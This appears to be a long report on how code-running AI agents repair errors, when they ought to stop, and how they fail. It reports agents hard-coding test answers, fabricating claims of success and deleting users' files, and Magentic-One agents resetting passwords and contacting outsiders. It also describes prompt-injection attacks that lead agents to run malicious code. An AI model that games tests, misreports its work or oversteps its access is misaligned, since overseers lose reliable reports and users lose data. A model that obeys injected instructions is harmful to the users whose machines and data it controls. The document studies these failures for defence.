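| Kind of error | What the message contains | What the model still has to work out |
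|---|---|---|
| Syntax error (the text isn't valid Python) | The line where Python gave up | Whether the mistake is on that line or an earlier one |
| Name error (the code uses an undefined name) | The name and the line | Whether to define it, import it or correct the spelling |
| Error inside a library | A long traceback, mostly through other people's code | Which of the script's own inputs caused it |
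| Failed test | At best, the input, the expected result and the actual result | Which step of the logic is wrong |
| Timeout | Only the fact that time ran out | Whether the code is slow, stuck or waiting for something |
| Wrong answer with no test | Nothing | That there is an error at all |

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair their answers to short Python problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 such problems, the models repaired about 77% of name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failed tests. Failed tests were also the most common kind of error for every model.

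An agent can also misread an error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder and used sudo, a program that runs a command with an administrator's rights. The computer returned the error "sudo: not found", which only means that sudo wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo, then called sudo for another step and produced the same error. Although the folder now existed, the agent took the error as further proof that it had no access. It then set up a folder with the right access rules, but in the wrong place.

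False assumptions like this one caused 30.7% of the 1,184 failed runs, more than any other problem. In another 4.4%, the model misread the output.

### How much repair rounds help

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023, not the EnvPilot team) described an early experiment in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. They put a few worked examples of debugging in the model's input and did no extra training. In a full round, the model wrote a program, explained it line by line, and received feedback on whether it was correct. The feedback ranged from a notice that the program was wrong to the details of a failed test. The researchers allowed ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

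One benchmark was MBPP, which has 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The model saw one test, and the other two were used only for final scoring. GPT-4 solved 72.8% of the problems at first and 80.6% after using test results to repair its code. When told only that its program was wrong, it reached 78.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning that the program was wrong, not from the details of the test results.

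Running the code still mattered, because even the bare notice depended on a test result. GPT-4 reached only about 76% when it had to judge its programs without running them. Codex, an older OpenAI model, fell from 61.4% to 57.6% in the simplest version of this setup, presumably because it broke correct programs while trying to fix them.

The newer models Arimbur tested all gained from repair, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on a 257-problem version of MBPP. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was typical. It solved 136 of the 164 HumanEval problems at the first attempt, then 11, 2, 3 and 1 more in the four repair rounds, leaving 11 unsolved. Across the models, the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Repairs also worked better when the model first had to work out what the error meant and what had caused it. This added 5.5 points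 to Llama 3.3 70B's gain, although its scores also varied by a few points between runs.

These problems are short, and each comes with tests. The benefit is less clear for bugs in real software. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from open-source Python projects, and varied how much code the agents could run. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.2, a ban on running tests and project scripts lowered the share of bugs fixed by only 1.25 percentage points on average. The ban also cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

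One reason is that the commercial agents often got the fix right, or wrong, in a single edit. Another is that their own tests missed many faults. For 81% to 100% of the bugs they failed to fix, the code had passed those tests, so no error message prompted another round.

The result doesn't show that running code is useless. Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban, and when the researchers blocked test commands in the software, it fixed 63 of 100 bugs instead of 67. With so few bugs, the study can't rule out a real difference of a few points. A bug report also gives a model a written description of the problem to reason from, whereas the share-price question couldn't be answered until a script fetched the data.

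Repair matters more in long tasks because there are more chances to go wrong. Of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs. But in 92% of the successful runs, and only 37% of the failed ones, the agent acted on at least one sign while it could still recover. Some of that gap may be because the failed runs had harder tasks, where the right response is less obvious.

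### Repairing or starting afresh

Instead of repairing a failed program, an agent can discard it and give the model the original task again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt has a chance p = 0.30 of success. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.70^5, or 83%. If the agent instead keeps repairing the same program, and its chance of success halves each round after the second attempt, the five chances are 0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375, and the chance of at least one success falls to 63%. If the agent starts afresh once, after the second attempt, and this resets the pattern, the chance is 80%.

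Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. A model that always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest also has an average p of 0.30, but four more attempts would not help it. The formula also assumes that the agent can recognize a success. It needs a good test to do this, because otherwise it has no way to choose between its five answers.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, pointed out that each repair uses up an attempt, so a fair test compares the drafts and repairs together with an equal number of fresh programs. They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, and found that writing several different first drafts helped more than repairing the same one many times. Ten first drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, while two first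 drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh programs.

Better diagnoses also led to more successful repairs. When human programmers explained the faults in place of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A short explanation from a person may therefore help more than several further rounds of repair.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repair stops working. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and fitted a curve to the results:

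E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so effectiveness halved about every one and a half attempts. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The curve fitted three of the models poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, leaving no decline to measure.

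Part of this decline would occur even if the model debugged equally well in every round, because the easy errors are fixed first and the hardest problems are left for later rounds. But Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation partway through, while keeping the total at six attempts. They tested nine models with an earlier and a later restart, and each model did better with at least one of the two than with no restart. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, while models that already scored above 90% gained about three points at most. The failed attempts in the conversation therefore seem to have held the models back.

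Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found a likely reason. The experiment used small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). After a failure, the model had up to eight retries. In three conditions, it received the task alone, the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, or the failed program with the test output. In a fourth, it also had to write a diagnosis.

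The smallest model solved 74.9% of problems when given only the task, and 68.8% in each of the other conditions. At 7 billion parameters there was no clear difference. When the models were shown their failed program, they wrote nearly the same program again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when given only the task. Verma calls this anchoring. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a similar study of small models, argues that the value of feedback should come from the outside evidence in it, but Verma found no measurable benefit from the test output over the bare notice.

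Larger models make better use of feedback. In Arimbur's comparison, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of problems with repairs and 90.9% with five fresh attempts, which used twice as many tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did better with fresh attempts, solving 79.9% of problems against 76.8% with repairs. The fresh attempts were sampled with more randomness, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Still, both studies suggest that repair is worthwhile once a model's first draft is usually close to right.

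For a capable model, it therefore makes sense to try one or two repairs and then start afresh. Clearing the conversation still leaves files and packages on the disk, though, and these can cause the same error again. Repeated attempts are also a poor idea when the script has effects outside the computer, such as sending an email.

### Agents that repeat the same error

Wu and colleagues tested AutoGen on ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. One agent planned the actions and a second carried them out. The pair sometimes got stuck repeating errors because the model overlooked basic facts, such as having to pick up an object before examining it. The researchers added a third agent that supplied such facts when errors began to recur. Adding this agent raised performance by an average of 15% on 134 tasks.

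The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo and involved no programming, so the figure is weak evidence about current coding agents. But the approach also applies to coding agents, because a stuck agent needs information it didn't have in the last round. This could be the documentation of a library or a printout of the data the script is supposed to read.

The software has to detect the loop to step in at the right time. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent makes an earlier tool call again with the same inputs and gets the same result. In one example, an agent counting servers on a grid ran the same search three times because it never marked the server it had found. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts three or more identical calls in a row, and found them in 12.4% of one model's runs. *DeLoop*'s rule is better suited to an agent that checks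 on a slow download, because the result changes as the download progresses and the checks don't count as repeats.

Ordinary software can apply such rules with almost no computation. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks for repeated commands that repeatedly fail and prompts the model to try something different, without using another model.

Zhao and colleagues studied what agents did after a run was beyond recovery. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mainly repeated the same approach. In 24%, it kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Each repair was plausible and somewhat different from the last, so a search for identical commands would miss many of these repairs.

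*TokenEconomizer* (2026) adds a second stage when simple counts suggest that an agent is in a loop. A language model reads a summary of the agent's last 24 actions. It treats changing errors as a sign of progress, and repeated edits with the same failure as a sign that the agent is stuck.

### When to stop

An agent can also give up too early. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an import error alone isn't enough reason to stop. If the agent also tries and fails to install or download the missing library, it has enough evidence to ask for help, or to finish what it can and say that it couldn't test the result.

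Hopeless runs are hard to recognize early. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs and judge whether each was already beyond recovery. Even with the task's requirements to hand, it caught only 28.8% of those that were. Developers therefore need fixed limits too. The following rules fit the experiments, although nobody has tested this exact combination:

1. Allow two repair rounds, and have the model identify the cause before it rewrites the code.
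2. If the second repair fails, clear the conversation and start once more from the original task.
3. If the same command gives the same result twice, point this out to the model. If it happens a third time, stop.
4. Set a limit on attempts, time and cost, and ask a person when the agent reaches it. For a short script, five or six attempts are usually enough.
5. Record whether the result is checked, unchecked or incomplete.

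AG2 Classic's default of 100 automatic replies is far too high for the fourth rule. Longer tasks do need a higher limit, since an agent may spend several steps reading files before it changes anything. In Terminal-Bench, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. On the last rule, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) advises developers to name the possible end states in advance and never to count an error as a success.

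### When the program runs but the result is wrong

The stock-chart script from February 2024 ended with exit code 0, but its chart was wrong because the script added up the daily percentage changes. Their sum isn't the total gain, since each percentage applies to a different price.

Suppose a share costs $100. It rises by 50% to $150, then falls by 50% to $75. The percentage changes sum to 0, but the holder has lost 25%. The correct return is the last price divided by the first, minus 1.

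The error can go in either direction. Two rises of 10% sum to 20%, but the real gain is 21%. The error can also be too small to notice on a chart. If a share alternately rises and falls by 3% for forty trading days, the changes again sum to 0, but the holder has lost 1.8%.

The script also has two smaller faults. It labels the vertical axis "Percentage Gain" but plots fractions, so a gain of 20% appears as 0.2. It calculates the year's gain from the closing price on the first trading day of January, which leaves out that day's change.

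Python raised no error because every line of code was valid. In the transcript AG2 published, the assistant agent told the user to check that the chart had two lines, with dates on one axis and percentage gains on the other. A person who followed this advice would probably have accepted the chart. Running the script again would have produced the same mistake.

Three other checks could have caught it:

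- **Calculate the gain another way.** Divide each share's last price by its first, subtract 1, and compare the result with the end of its line. The comparison has to be strict, since a tolerance of five percentage points would let an error of 1.8 points through.
- **Use made-up prices with a known answer.** For prices of 100, 150 and 75, the function should return −25%. The script's method returns 0.
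- **Compare the result with a published figure.** This could also reveal the missing first day, provided that the published figure starts from the last closing price of the previous year.

The second check is the most useful because large swings make the error obvious. Asking the model to reread its own code is less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident about their first answers when they couldn't run tests.

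In longer tasks, a silent error can spoil everything that follows. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. Its second command was supposed to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. Most likely the search found nothing, in which case the command would have left the agent in the current folder and returned exit code 0, which signals success. The agent then built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Printing the current folder's path after the second step would have revealed the problem.

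Such delays are common. In the failed runs, the decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, and its first visible sign appeared at about step 16.

### Passing a test without solving the task

A test can catch errors that don't show up in the exit code, but an agent may pass a weak test without doing the job. If a test for the stock chart only checked that the picture file existed, a blank picture would pass. Comparing the gain with one stored number would be a better test, but a script could still pass by printing that number.

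*SpecBench* (2026) includes an extreme case. An agent had to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into a form a computer can run. Instead, it wrote a program that recognized the public test files and returned stored answers. The program scored 97% on those tests and 0% on tests the agent hadn't seen.

Most of the gaps in SpecBench have a less deliberate cause. When agents built a database, they often wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping data. Each part passed its own test, but the parts failed when a query combined them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also distinguishes deliberate exploitation from tests that are too weak. In one of its cases, an agent received credit for writing seven working tests even though it put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the task required.

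Agents also report successes that never happened. Zhao and colleagues found made-up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. A claim of success after a long series of failed repairs therefore deserves an especially careful check.

The best protection is a set of tests that the agent can neither read nor change. These tests should use new inputs and combine features that the visible tests check separately. For the stock chart, a hidden test could generate several random price series and compare the gains the script calculates with the correct ones. A script that returned a stored answer would fail, as would one that added up the daily changes.

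## Accidents when code runs directly on your computer

A hidden test checks a program only after the program has run. When code runs locally, the program may already have deleted files by then, and the test can't restore them. In the best-known losses of 2026, the agents were doing routine tasks, such as deleting temporary files or refreshing a copy of a project.

### What the code can reach

A script that runs locally has its user's permissions, so it can access the user's documents and photos. It can also use saved credentials, because keys for servers and cloud services are often stored in plain text files in the user's home folder. It can contact other machines on the user's network and stop other programs the user is running.

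The operating system blocks some actions, such as changing another user's private files without administrator rights, but the resulting error may appear too late to serve as a warning. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex began deleting files all over the C: drive, and the user noticed only when permission errors appeared for some application files. By then about 700 GB was gone. Files on a second drive are not safe either. Another user in the thread, who had moved the standard Windows folders to the D: drive to save space, lost about 240 GB there.

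The working folder of AutoGen's local executor doesn't limit which files a script can open either. It is only where the system starts looking when a program gives a file name without a full path. If the folder is /home/ana/agent, a script that opens "results.csv" gets the file in that folder. Opening "../taxes.pdf" gets a file one level up, in /home/ana, because two dots stand for the parent folder. The full path "/home/ana/photos" leads to the same photos wherever the script starts.

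Confining a program takes a separate mechanism, such as a sandbox. Codex normally runs local commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Codex* explains that the sandbox typically limits these commands to the current workspace. With that limit in place, a command that tries to delete something in the parent folder fails.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer on Windows was using Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), the agent had instructions to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies the agent used to test its fixes.

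The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the developer's explanation of what happened next: the mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, and these led to the live project.

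A program that deletes a folder usually goes through it one item at a time, deleting each file and doing the same inside each subfolder. When it reaches a junction, which is a link to another folder, it should remove the link and leave that folder's contents alone. The agent's script instead followed the junctions and deleted the files in the linked folders, but left the junctions in place.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of those files, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. If the script had counted the files before deleting them, the total would have been more than seven times the number in the mirror.

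The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't help, because the agent treated the links as part of the mirror. Windows didn't block the deletion, because the developer had permission to delete those files. The agent reported the damage in a message that told the developer to stop and read, but the script had already finished.

The developer had no current copy of the project on a remote server. The script had also damaged the hidden folder inside the project where Git stores the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the files' contents were gone. Reddit users suggested recovery programs and the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports that the developer recovered anything, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

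All these figures, and the explanation, come from the developer's own Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes as deleted. Antipov notes that there is no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. The news reports add little evidence because they all rely on the same post. The explanation is still plausible, because programmers were making the same mistake with links long before language models existed.

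### A home folder lost during a safety test

A month earlier, an agent deleted developer Sebastien Guillemot's home folder, which held about 700 GB, while testing safeguards against accidental deletion. The sequence below combines Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* with 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026).

1. Guillemot's agents kept leaving junk in /tmp, a folder for temporary files. Guillemot asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete it afterwards, without touching files still in use.
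2. Fable added code to detect running agents and postpone the deletion. Guillemot found this too complicated and asked for something simpler.
3. Fable started a new copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's software classed the work as risky and switched to other models, first Opus 5 and then the less capable Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognize /tmp and the home folder as places it must not delete. The script passed.
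5. Opus 4.8 then set out to delete the test's own temporary files. The command used a variable that still held the path of the home folder.

With invented names, the fatal part looked something like this:

```
target = home_folder
check_that_script_refuses(target)   # passes
delete(target)                      # meant for the test's leftovers
```

The safeguard checked only the script under test, not the separate cleanup command. Each line is also reasonable by itself, so a reader has to remember what the variable contains to see the danger. The command did not delete the junk in /tmp, and although Guillemot noticed that something was wrong and stopped the process, it was too late to prevent the damage.

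Both reports put the lost work at one week, which suggests that older work existed elsewhere, but neither describes a recovery of the deleted data. Guillemot first gave a different explanation from the one in these reports. In an August 26 post, which Campbell (2026) shared on Mastodon, Guillemot wrote that Claude had tested the sandbox by running the deletion command on the home folder, and that "The sandbox didn't work." In the later version, the sandbox worked, but the code around it did the damage. Both versions rest on Guillemot's account and the terminal output that Guillemot published.

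The switch to a weaker model may have contributed, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but one incident isn't enough to show this, and stronger models made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Opus 5 mistook a home folder for a temporary backup, deleted it while trying to undo an error, and replied "Sorry, typo".

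### Damage beyond the user's files

An agent running code on a server can disrupt programs that may serve many other people. In November 2026, a Codex user called lasertiger filed a bug report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. The user was running GPT-6 Sol on a Linux machine in Amazon's cloud, and said that the agent had been told only to reboot the machine but also ran "random scripts", at a cost of more than $10,000. Systemd starts and manages the other services on most Linux systems, so damage to it can stop a server from starting properly. This is one user's report, and the cost is the user's own figure.

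Network access allows a different kind of accident. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes Microsoft's tests of a team of five agents built on AutoGen. During testing, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In other runs, agents noticed that a practice site was not the real Reddit and tried to reach the real one, but network restrictions stopped them. Agents also accepted websites' terms and conditions without asking anyone.

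In a few cases, the agents tried to get help from people outside the test. They tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and one drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a human observer stepped in.

The researchers saw this firsthand and kept logs, so the evidence is better than for most of the deletion cases. The models, mainly GPT-4o, are old, and the paper doesn't give the share of runs that went wrong in these ways. The tests ran in containers, which protect the host's files but can't undo a sent email. The test agents had no logged-in browser or mail program, but an agent running on someone's own computer might well find one.

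### Paths that lead somewhere else

In both large losses, a path pointed to a different location from the one intended. Links and reused variables are only two of the ways this can happen.

Another is a shorthand symbol. In December 2025, Claude Code ran this command on a user's Mac:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The command rm -rf deletes folders and everything in them without asking. In this case it listed three project folders and then the user's entire home folder, according to a diagnosis by Claude that Willison (2025) quotes. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* says that the command deleted the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and that this broke logins in every app, including Claude Code. Docker has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells isolation products, but the command itself leaves little doubt that it would cause this kind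 of damage.

Models can make similar mistakes with environment variables. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the path of the home folder, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This is the best-supported of the deletion cases because OpenAI itself confirmed it.

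Sottiaux's summary doesn't explain the mistake, but it may have the same cause as the first error in the share-price session, where a script relied on a variable defined in another process. If a model redefines HOME in one command and deletes the folder in a separate one, the second command may still use HOME's original value.

The path in a command can also change before it reaches the operating system. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a Codex command that should have removed a small test folder but apparently deleted the contents of the whole workspace. The command passed through two shells (programs that interpret typed commands), which treat quotation marks and special characters differently. The user who reported the deletion thinks the folder's name was lost between the two shells. If so, a person who read the original command would have seen nothing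 wrong.

### Errors that lead to more drastic commands

An agent in a repair round looks for a way past an error, and deleting whatever is blocking it often works. The September loss began this way, when the agent replaced a script that couldn't refresh the mirror with one that deleted the mirror. In Magentic-One, when a login failed, an agent tried to reset the password.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports a milder form of the habit in an earlier model, which sometimes deleted a file and created it again after failing to apply an edit to it. The result is correct if both steps succeed, but the file is missing if someone interrupts the agent after the first step or the second one fails. A safer script would write the new version under another name and replace the old file only once the new one was complete.

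The output gives the model little indication that a fix is riskier than the error it is meant to repair. An error produces a message, but a successful deletion usually prints nothing and returns exit code 0, so the agent can treat it as progress.

### Too little time to intervene

The September script deleted roughly 500 files a second. At that rate, the ten-second limit in AG2's example would have allowed about 5,000 deletions, and the 60-second default in Microsoft's local executor about 30,000. Microsoft's executor also discards the output after a timeout, so the model wouldn't receive a list of the deleted files.

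The model can't stop the code while it is running, because AutoGen's command-line executors return the output only after the code has ended. A person watching the screen could stop it, but would have to recognize the problem within seconds.

Slow deletions can be as dangerous as fast ones. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's account of a command that it had meant for a single conflicting folder. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had deleted the source code of the whole web application. Someone could have stopped it in that time, but evidently nobody knew that it needed stopping.

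Commands such as rm bypass the trash, and how long the deleted files can be recovered depends on the drive. On older hard disks, the contents usually remain until new data overwrites them, so a recovery program has a fair chance of restoring them. Most modern solid-state drives receive a signal called TRIM that marks the space as unused, and the drive may then erase the data within minutes.

### How often such losses happen

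News reports can't show how often these accidents happen, because they cover the dramatic cases, rarely mention minor ones such as a deleted folder restored from a backup, and don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Bug trackers have the same problem. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* lists three independent reports between April 25 and May 8, 2026, all from people who lost work they had not yet committed to Git. Without the total number of sessions, we can't tell whether three losses is alarming, as it would be in ten thousand sessions, or remarkably few, as it would be in a hundred million.

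People also sometimes blame the wrong program. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes from a project, then found that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running.

*OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which is in a better position to count the GPT-5.6 deletions, called them rare. But "rare" and "a handful of reports" don't give a rate either. Sottiaux's list of circumstances is more useful to someone deciding how to run an agent, but it needs careful reading because a sandbox would have blocked many such deletions. Most reports would therefore come from unprotected computers even if the model made the same mistake equally often everywhere.

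Even a very low rate can matter to people who use agents all day. Suppose, with invented figures, that one command in 100,000 destroys something important, and that a developer's agent runs 50 commands a day on 250 days a year. That makes 12,500 commands, and the chance of at least one loss in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^12,500 ≈ 12%.

A company with 100 such developers could expect about a dozen losses a year, although each developer would probably go several years without seeing one.

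## Malicious instructions that reach a code-running agent

In the deletions of 2026, the agents were trying to do what their users had asked. An agent can also run harmful code because of prompt injection, in which a stranger puts an instruction into a file, web page or other text that the agent is likely to read, and the model follows it as if it were part of the job. The user is honest and may never see the instruction.

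### From a text file to a running command

Prompt injection can work even when Python and the operating system have no faults. A user might ask an agent why a downloaded project won't start. The agent opens the project's files, which adds their contents to the model's input alongside the system message and the user's question. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model has learned how much weight to give them only from training, and it can get this wrong. If it follows an instruction in a file and writes a command, the code executor runs that command like any other. Under local execution, the command has all the user's permissions.

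*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case that the security company Forever Security disclosed on October 22, 2026. A customer's Downloads folder contained a file called AGENTS.md, a common name for standing instructions to coding agents. The file contained an instruction to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't find out how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code. Agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files, and the name alone doesn't show whether a file came from the user.

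Attackers can also exploit an agent's attempts to fix errors. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this*, reports a demonstration in which researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN prepared a GitHub project that contained no malicious code. Claude Code ran into an error and, while trying to fix it, fetched and ran hostile code that the researchers had stored elsewhere on the internet. Checking the project's files beforehand would not have revealed that code.

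### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, warn about a combination known as the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted text and a connection to the outside. An attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted text that tells the agent to send the private data out over the connection, but the theft fails if any of the three is missing.

Useful agents often combine exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a connection to the outside. To fix a bug, for example, an agent may read a stranger's bug report, search a company's private code and download a library. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could lead coding agents to sensitive data. The attacker didn't need access to the data because the agents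 could use the developer's access.

Wang and Zheng argue that a single sandbox can't prevent this combination, since a legitimate step often needs all three parts. They suggest dividing a task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that text. This protects against theft but not all damage, since an injected command that deletes files needs only the untrusted text and permission to delete.

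### How agents pass on a stranger's instruction

When several agents share a task, they can lose track of where an instruction came from. Suppose one agent reads web pages, another runs code, and a third, the orchestrator, assigns the work. The first agent opens a hostile page that imitates a routine technical problem, and it reports the problem and the supposed fix. The orchestrator treats this as an ordinary status report and tells the second agent to run the fix. The second agent receives the instruction from a source it trusts, with no sign that an outsider wrote it. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its authority.

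AutoGen's original pair of agents has a similar weakness, because the assistant agent's model receives a script's output as though a user had typed it. If the script prints a web page, the model receives the page's text labeled as a user message.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested how often such attacks work on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, mostly with default settings. A user asked the system to look at a web page, and the page was designed to make it download and run a program that would give an outsider control of the computer. The researchers changed the code executor to record the attempt instead of running the program. They varied the user's wording and the imitated error and ran each variant ten times, so each figure below is based on about 60 runs.

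| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The three AutoGen rows differ in how the system decides which agent acts next. Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% across models, but simple averages of the table's figures for AutoGen are 67% to 77%, so the published averages may be weighted or contain an error.

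GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user directly asked it to, and it refused 72% of those requests. But it ran the program in more than half of the trials when the request came through a web page and other agents. Standard prompt injections from earlier research almost never worked on these systems, so testing with only those injections would have made the systems look safe.

A refusal by one agent can fail to protect the whole system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code executor ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which instructed it to run the code. Another AutoGen system was asked only to describe a harmless file, but it also explored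 the folder, found one of the researchers' hostile files and ran it.

A container would have kept these programs away from the rest of the computer, but not from any data inside the container. In a separate test on Crew AI, the researchers tried to make the system collect personal information and send it out. They succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the instructions came from a local file or a web page.

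All four models date from 2024, and the researchers tested no defenses, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. They also didn't try the same pages on a single agent, so the experiment shows that these systems were easy to attack, but not that dividing the work among several agents made them easier to attack.

### Refusing in words and running in practice

If an injected instruction reaches the model that writes the code, the model may still refuse because the action is dangerous. Researchers have measured how often models refuse dangerous requests, but mostly when the requests come from the user.

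*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of how code-running agents respond to malicious instructions. Its part on running code has 4,050 test cases in 25 scenarios, from deleting a system's list of user accounts to using an insecure random number generator. Some requests contain the code, in Python or the shell language Bash, and others describe in English what the code should do. Each case runs in a Docker container. A script then checks what happened, for instance by looking for the file the agent was told to delete. Each result counts as a refusal, a failed attempt or a successful attack.

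Guo and colleagues tested 19 agents built from three research frameworks and various models. The agents refused more often when a request threatened the operating system or its files than when the code contained a security bug. They refused requests described in English less often than requests written as code, and refused Bash less often than Python. Safety reminders in the instructions helped somewhat, but the attack success rate stayed high.

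By July 2026, Ge, Sun and colleagues had extended this approach in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*. They took their unsafe operations from RedCode's 25 scenarios, with 30 in each. They first asked an agent directly to perform each operation, then presented it as a step in routine work, such as a software test or an attempt to reproduce a crash. If that failed, another model revised the request, with up to two rounds of revision and four versions in each. The researchers judged success by the agent's tool calls, the program's output and the changed files, not by what the agent said.

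| Agent | Form of the request | Refused when direct | Carried out when direct | Carried out after disguise and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.1 | Code | 17% | 80% | 97% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.1 | Description | 14% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 28% | 70% | 92% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Description | 34% | 61% | 87% |

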